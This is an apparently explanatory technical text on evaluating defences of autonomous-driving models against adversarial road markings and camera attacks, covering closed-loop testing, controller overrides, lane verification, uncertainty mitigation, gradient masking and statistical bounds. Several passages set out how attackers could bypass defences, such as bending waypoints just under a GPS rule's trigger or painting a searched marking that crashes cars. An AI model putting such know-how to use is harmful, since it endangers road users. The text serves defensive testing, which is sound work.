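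The cars' own displays were less consistent. On faded markings, Hyundai's display reported a missing lane more often than on clear ones (23% of seconds compared with 14%), but Toyota's did so less often (21% compared with 31%). Yang, Ding and colleagues estimate that, across all the cars, the display gave a warning in only 47% of the seconds when the markings were hard to detect. When it gave no warning and the driver was not steering, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds. They had no independent record of what the cars could detect, and their estimate largely follows OpenPilot's confidence. Still, it suggests that a driver might get no warning if a defence made a model miss a real line.

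Tests of temporary markings in Minnesota were more encouraging. Researchers working for the state's transport department drove a Tesla Model Y, a Toyota Corolla, a Hyundai Elantra and a Volvo semi-tractor through simulated roadworks with lane shifts and removed or masked lines. In *Steering the Future*, the contractor, SRF Consulting, reports that all four performed well and disengaged only briefly in certain conditions. These are its own initial results, and it gives no failure rates. The full evaluation, described in SRF's *Lane-Keeping System Evaluation in MnDOT Work Zones*, also covers live roadworks and compares each car's lane status with data from a control vehicle.

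Orange lines seem acceptable to human drivers. In a three-year study of roadworks by California's transport department, two surveys found a clear preference for them, and the lines did no apparent harm to lane keeping (Caltrans, 2025). This makes orange a practical cue to include in training, but the study does not show how well a driving model would follow it.

### Measuring the loss

A developer can measure the loss of clean performance by having the original and the defended model drive the same ordinary routes without attacks, with the same weather, traffic and starting positions. The loss is the difference between the two models in infractions and in distance from the correct path.

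The second set contains unusual markings that the car should obey, such as lane shifts with the old lines still visible, orange lines and worn lines with black borders. Each scene needs a matching scene in which a similar line is meaningless, like the skid mark in the example. The model passes a pair only if it obeys the meaningful line and ignores the similar one. A model that follows every diagonal line or ignores them all therefore passes no pairs.

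The developer can repeat the lane shifts without cones, and then without other traffic, to find out which cues the model depends on. The developer can also fade a real lane line gradually and record when each model loses it. If the original model follows the line down to 10% contrast but the defended one only down to 20%, the defence has made worn roads more dangerous, even if both models drive equally well on fresh paint.

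The second set has to be fairly large. If it has 40 lane shifts and the share that the model obeys falls from 95% to 90%, the difference is two scenes. Detecting that fall reliably takes about 430 scenes per model if the models drive different scenes, and usually fewer if they drive the same ones. Several people should also agree on the correct action in each scene. Where they can't agree, the fairest test may be whether the car slows down.

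## Testing a defended model in closed loop and as part of a whole car

Much of the evidence on defended planners comes from open-loop tests. Two models can get the same open-loop score even if only one of them would stay in its lane.

Take a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, driving at 54 km/h with 0.85 metres to spare on each side of its lane. The model steers ten times per second. Model A steers 0.2 degrees too far left in every frame. Model B is exactly right in 24 frames out of 25 and 5 degrees too far left in the other one. Over 25 frames, both have an average error of 0.2 degrees. If the steering is wrong by a constant angle $\varphi$ and the distance between the axles is $\ell$, then after a distance $d$ the car has moved sideways by about

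$$y \approx \frac{\tan\varphi}{2\ell}\, d^2$$

Model A therefore crosses the lane line after 37 metres, or 2.5 seconds. Model B's error turns the car by 2.7 degrees, but if model B steers back equally sharply in the next frame, the car ends up only 7 centimetres to the left. Yet by squared error, model B would look 25 times worse than model A.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared the planning errors of seven planners with their driving scores in CARLA and found no significant correlation. UniAD had the smallest planning error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score.

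Open-loop scores that count predicted collisions and progress along the route agree better with closed-loop results. Across eight planners, the NAVSIM benchmark's score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving. However, it ranked the cautious planner SafeDrive third, while the closed-loop test, which penalises slow driving, ranked it fifth. *iPad* (2025) even reports a negative correlation between open-loop collision scores and closed-loop performance across saved versions of one planner, possibly because recorded traffic cannot react to the car.

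None of these comparisons involved attacks, but an open-loop test could also misjudge a defence. For example, it could count an error when the model sensibly slows down at a strange marking that the recorded driver ignored.

### When the controller overrides the model

A closed-loop test also covers the software between the model's output and the wheels. If the car stays in its lane, that software, rather than the defence, may have kept it there.

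In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Wong, Li and colleagues tested three complete driving systems, or agents, from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. They left the submitted code and model weights unchanged. NEAT predicts waypoints, Rails outputs driving commands, and TCP does both. The attacker knew the parameters of each agent's model but not the rest of the agent.

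The researchers chose two locations in CARLA, a straight road and a right turn, that the agents normally drove without infractions. They recorded five to eight drives through each, optimised patches on the recorded images, and then inserted the patches into the simulator. Some patches were meant to stop the car on the straight road, and others to steer it into the opposite lane or make it miss the turn.

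The stopping patches worked against all three agents. The steering patches changed the models' predictions, but the cars stayed on course. NEAT and TCP convert their waypoints into an aim angle $e_t$ and pass it to a PID controller, which calculates the steering $s_t$ from the current angle, a sum over recent frames and the latest change:

$$s_t = K_P\, e_t + K_I \sum_k e_{t-k} + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

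The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the weight of each term. Because the sum changes slowly, a brief error in the aim angle may have little effect. Both agents also follow a GPS-based rule that makes them steer towards the next target on the route if the waypoints point too far away from it.

Wong and colleagues disabled these rules to find out what had blocked the attack. In another test, they replaced the predicted aim angle with a constant left turn.

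| Agent | Stopping patch | Steering patch | Steering patch, rules disabled | Constant left turn, rules disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Car stopped | Stayed in lane | Left lane | Left lane |
| NEAT | Car stopped | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane | Left lane |
| Rails | Car stopped | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

With the rules active, even the constant left turn did not take TCP or NEAT out of the lane. The researchers calculate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible at at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town. With the rules off, NEAT's controller probably compensated for the patch's weaker effect.

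The study covers only two locations and gives no failure rates. It also reports no steering attack on Rails, which uses no GPS targets and so may be the easiest of the three to steer off course. The attacker did not try to get around the rules. Someone who knew the GPS rule could design a patch that bends the waypoints by slightly less than the amount that triggers it. The rule also depends on accurate target points, which a simulator supplies but a real car may lack, for instance if roadworks have made its map wrong.

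A similar override affects Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark built on CARLA. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's standard controller replaces the model's steering with the direction of the route target in more than half of all frames in some scenarios. The researchers removed the override and retested two planners on ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. A program that ignored the cameras and steered towards the target at 18 km/h scored 48.57.

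A defended planner could therefore pass an attack test on this benchmark while the controller does most of the steering. A developer should run the test with the controller's overrides on to assess the whole car, and again with them off to show what the training has contributed.

### How camera attacks affected two complete agents

Additional sensors and safety rules don't always prevent failure. In *AD²*, Sahu and colleagues attacked only the camera images of two other Leaderboard agents, Transfuser and Interfuser. Both also use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and Interfuser has a controller that applies safety limits.

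One attack simulated the blur that sound waves can cause. A second added faint patterns that make object detectors detect objects that aren't there, and a third simulated coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference. The agents drove a single route of 1,130 metres in heavy traffic. Their driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

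The table shows the scores when the attack altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame, at 20 frames per second. The ghost-object attack could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, and the interference was at its highest setting.

| Attack | Transfuser, every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser, every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
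| None | 100 | – | – | 74.2 | – | – |
| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interference | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

Continuous blur reduced Transfuser's driving score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74.24 to 1.47. Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck. Interfuser's score generally fell less, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to its cautious safety controller. That caution also made Interfuser run out of time when there was no attack.

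The smaller differences are unreliable. Scores such as 60, 36 and 21.6 are what one, two and three vehicle collisions would give in a single drive, so each entry probably comes from one run. Interfuser also scored higher with strong interference in every eleventh frame than with no attack. The continuous blur results are too extreme to dismiss as chance variation, but they come from one route and the attack did not involve road markings.

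Sahu and colleagues also built a detector that compares overlapping images from three cameras across two consecutive frames. It labels the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks. On 4,450 test examples from a route not used in training, it got every label right.

This result doesn't show that the detector would recognise a different attack, because it was trained on the same three attacks. In a separate analysis without attack labels, blurred images partly stood out from normal ones, but images with ghost objects or interference did not. The study also assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector, and it did not connect the detector to the car.

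The detector would probably miss painted lines because it checks for differences between cameras and between frames, and real paint appears in the right place in every view.

### Checking lanes before the car follows them

Lane verification checks whether a detected lane line looks real before the car uses it. *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Ju and Wagner, 2021) does this with a small separate network, so the lane detector needs no retraining.

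The program fits a curve to each detected line and cuts out a narrow strip of the image along it. It then straightens the strip into a picture of 128 by 40 pixels, so that bends and perspective no longer affect its shape. A second network classifies the strip as showing a real or fake lane line. It was trained on strips along real lane lines and along invented curves that started on a real line and then veered away. This check can catch an error that adversarial training has left in the detector, such as a lane reported where the image shows only asphalt.

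Xu and colleagues tested the method with LaneNet, a lane detector, on recorded highway images. Their main attack changed every pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255 to create a false lane of the attacker's choice. With a threshold chosen to reject about 5% of real lanes, verification caught 96% of the false ones.

They then attacked the verifier too. Straightening the strip blocks the gradient, so they could not optimise the image against both networks at once. Instead, they first made the detector output a false lane, then altered the pixels in the strip until the verifier accepted the lane, and copied these changes back into the image. Detection fell to 90%. The table shows the percentage of false lanes that the verifier accepted at different thresholds.

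| Real lanes rejected | Pixel changes, ordinary attack | Pixel changes, adaptive attack | Road patch, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 49.6 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 21.0 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 1.0 |

When the verifier wrongly rejected 1% of real lanes, it accepted 49.6% of the false lanes from the adaptive attack. Stricter settings catch more false lanes but would interfere with ordinary driving. The system processed 27 frames per second, so with two lane lines in view, a 5% rate of wrong rejections would mean almost three per second on average.

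The adaptive attack was also fairly weak. Its second stage could undo what the first had done, and repeating both stages up to four times made the attack less successful. Xu and colleagues left a fully differentiable attack to future work, so the 90% figure may overstate how well verification would work against a stronger attack.

Another reason the results for road patches may be too favourable is that the verifier had to judge lanes that were mostly missing from the image. The patches could not create a complete false lane, so the researchers cut out the strip along the attacker's intended curve instead of the line LaneNet had found.

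Verification would do little against a white line that someone had painted, because the strip would show a real line. It also needs a list of lane lines to check, which a planner such as VAD produces but CARLA's imitation learner does not.

### Responding to uncertainty

Another way to limit the damage is to change how the car drives when its lane detector is unsure. Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Analysis of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering Systems*, placed a Dirty Road Patch in front of OpenPilot in a simulator. The system's confidence in the lane lines dropped before the car began to drift, about 10 metres ahead of the patch.

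OpenPilot's planner made poor use of this warning. When confidence in the lane lines fell, it relied more on the same network's predicted path, which the patch had also bent to one side.

Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, changed the planner and controller. Their method estimates two kinds of uncertainty for each point on a lane line. The network itself predicts the uncertainty due to noisy images, $\sigma^2_{\text{data}}$. To estimate the uncertainty due to gaps in its training, $\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$, the program runs the network 20 times with a random fifth of its units switched off and measures how much the results vary. It then adds the two:

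$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model}}$$

When confidence falls below a threshold, the program moves both lane lines inwards by $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ and plans a cautious path between them, relying more on the line with less uncertainty. With $c$ for the confidence, the final path is

$$p = (1-c)\,p_{\text{cautious}} + c\,p_{\text{original}}$$

The program also reuses the most confident lane estimate from the last 0.35 seconds and slows the car down.

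In closed-loop tests at 72 km/h, the patches moved a car running the original system 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways, enough to cross the lane line. With the mitigation, the car moved 0.1 to 0.4 metres, a reduction of 55% to 91% depending on the patch.

Jiao and colleagues report no attack aimed at the mitigation. An attacker could optimise the patch to bend the path while keeping confidence high, so that the cautious mode never starts. A clear false lane line might have the same effect without optimisation.

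Braking when the system's confidence is low creates another weakness, because a marking that only lowers confidence could slow the car in fast traffic. Worn markings could accidentally have the same effect.

### Hidden gradients

A defence can withstand a gradient attack by making the gradient useless, even though damaging changes to the image still exist. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the image reaches the model. A tiny change to a pixel then almost never changes the model's output, so the gradient is zero. PGD has no direction to follow, so it leaves the image unchanged and the attack fails.

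Rounding pixel values to one decimal place may not make the model any safer. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can raise one from 0.43 to 0.46, which changes its rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5. About a third of all pixels are close enough to a rounding boundary to be pushed across it in a chosen direction. The attacker can find useful changes by ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient, then testing them on the real system with rounding on.

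The straightening step in lane verification blocks gradients in a similar way. Adversarial training can also hide gradients by accident, as it did in Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifier.

Several checks can expose the problem. The tester can run Bayesian optimisation, which needs no gradients, and see whether it finds more damaging markings than the gradient search. Markings designed for the undefended model should not harm the defended model more than markings designed for the defended model itself. If the attacker is also allowed to paint longer or darker lines, the defended model's worst result should not improve. Better driving under attack than on bare roads, as in some of MA²T's results, is also a warning sign.

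An attack can also fail because it is weak, even when the gradients are fine. *Off the Rails* attributes GTRS-Dense's small loss under patches to the limits of a single patch designed for many scenes, not to general robustness.

### Comparing defended and undefended models

The main test is a new search for markings that make the defended model fail. The tester should know the model and the defence, and should keep extending the search until it stops finding worse patterns. Other comparisons are necessary to interpret the result:

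| Model | Markings | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | None | Ordinary driving before the defence |
| Defended | None | The cost of the defence |
| Undefended | Designed for this model | Whether the search can find damaging patterns |
| Defended | Designed for the undefended model | Whether the old attacks still work |
| Defended | Designed for this model | Robustness to a new attack |
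| Both | Random | How much the search adds |

The defended and undefended models should have the same architecture and the same amount of training, with the undefended one spending the extra time on roads without adversarial markings. Otherwise, an improvement could come from longer training.

The tester should also rerun the baselines instead of copying them from earlier papers. Wang, Jiang and colleagues report the same two clean driving scores for UniAD and VAD as Zhang and colleagues, but with the scores swapped between the models, so they are probably mislabelled in at least one of the papers.

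The search needs several objectives, because a weak one can make a model look safe. Absolute steering difference and path deviation would cover swerves. Another objective should reward unnecessary braking, since the stopping patches worked on all three Leaderboard agents and a test that checked only for lane departures would have missed those attacks.

The tester should keep entire types of marking out of training and tuning. If the model trained on straight lines, the tester could reserve zigzags, grey patches and shadows for testing. New random straight lines would be a much easier test.

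Training and simulation both involve chance, so a developer should train several copies of each model from different random seeds and repeat every drive with different traffic. The developer should report the spread between copies as well as the average, because one lucky training run could otherwise look like a successful defence.

### What 300 safe runs can prove

Suppose that the defended car drives over 300 randomly chosen markings without a failure. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence satisfies

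$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

No failures in 300 independent runs therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. For any large number of runs $n$, the limit is roughly $3/n$. At 30 seconds per run, a single simulator would need the following times:

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on failure rate | Simulator time |
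|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 25 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 days |

A single failure in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The 1% upper limit holds only if the runs are independent. If the 300 runs consist of 30 drives on each of ten roads, and the model either always or never fails on a given road, the test has only ten independent results, and the upper limit rises to 26%.

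The same calculation applies to a detector's false alarms. The AD² detector raised none on 1,780 normal test examples, which gives an upper limit of 0.17% on its false-alarm rate. At 20 checks per second, that would still allow a false alarm every 30 seconds. The examples also came from a single route, so they are not fully independent.

The 1% limit applies only to markings drawn from the tester's distribution and does not limit the success rate of an attacker who searches for the worst one. If one marking in 1,000 makes the car crash, a test of 300 random markings has a 74% chance of including none of these. An attacker who tried 3,000 random markings in a simulator would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a guided search could need far fewer attempts. The attacker could then paint that marking on the road, where it might crash every car that runs the same driving model.

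To measure this risk, the tester can count complete searches instead of single drives. If 300 searches, each on an independently chosen road, all fail, that search method probably succeeds on fewer than 1% of such roads, though a better search could succeed more often. At 8.3 hours per Bayesian search, the 300 searches would take about six and a half days on 16 simulators.

### From the simulator to a closed track

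Simulated paint may not look like real paint to the camera. Wong and colleagues had to switch off CARLA's lighting effects on their patches because the simulated daylight washed out the colours. Their results therefore don't show whether the patches would work in sunlight.

A developer can begin by running the model in a real car without letting it steer. Mohan and colleagues did this in an Audi Q8 at three crossings in Ingolstadt, Germany. Their models received live data, but the car ignored their predictions, which makes this kind of test open loop. The models were similarly accurate without an attack but differed clearly under one. The attacks altered numbers describing the scene, not the road itself.

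The next step is a trial on a closed track with a safety driver, removable tape and soft obstacles. The trial should include the worst markings from the simulator, random markings and bare road, in mixed order and at different times of day. The undefended model has to drive the same course. If the tape does not affect that model either, the attack has failed to transfer to the track and the trial has not tested the defence.

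Thousands of runs are hard to do on a track, and after thirty safe passes the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%. Track trials are therefore more useful for checking the simulator. The developer can compare each model's steering on the track with its simulated steering over the same marking. If the two disagree, more simulated runs won't help, and the developer has to correct how the simulator renders the paint or models the car before relying on the simulated failure rates.
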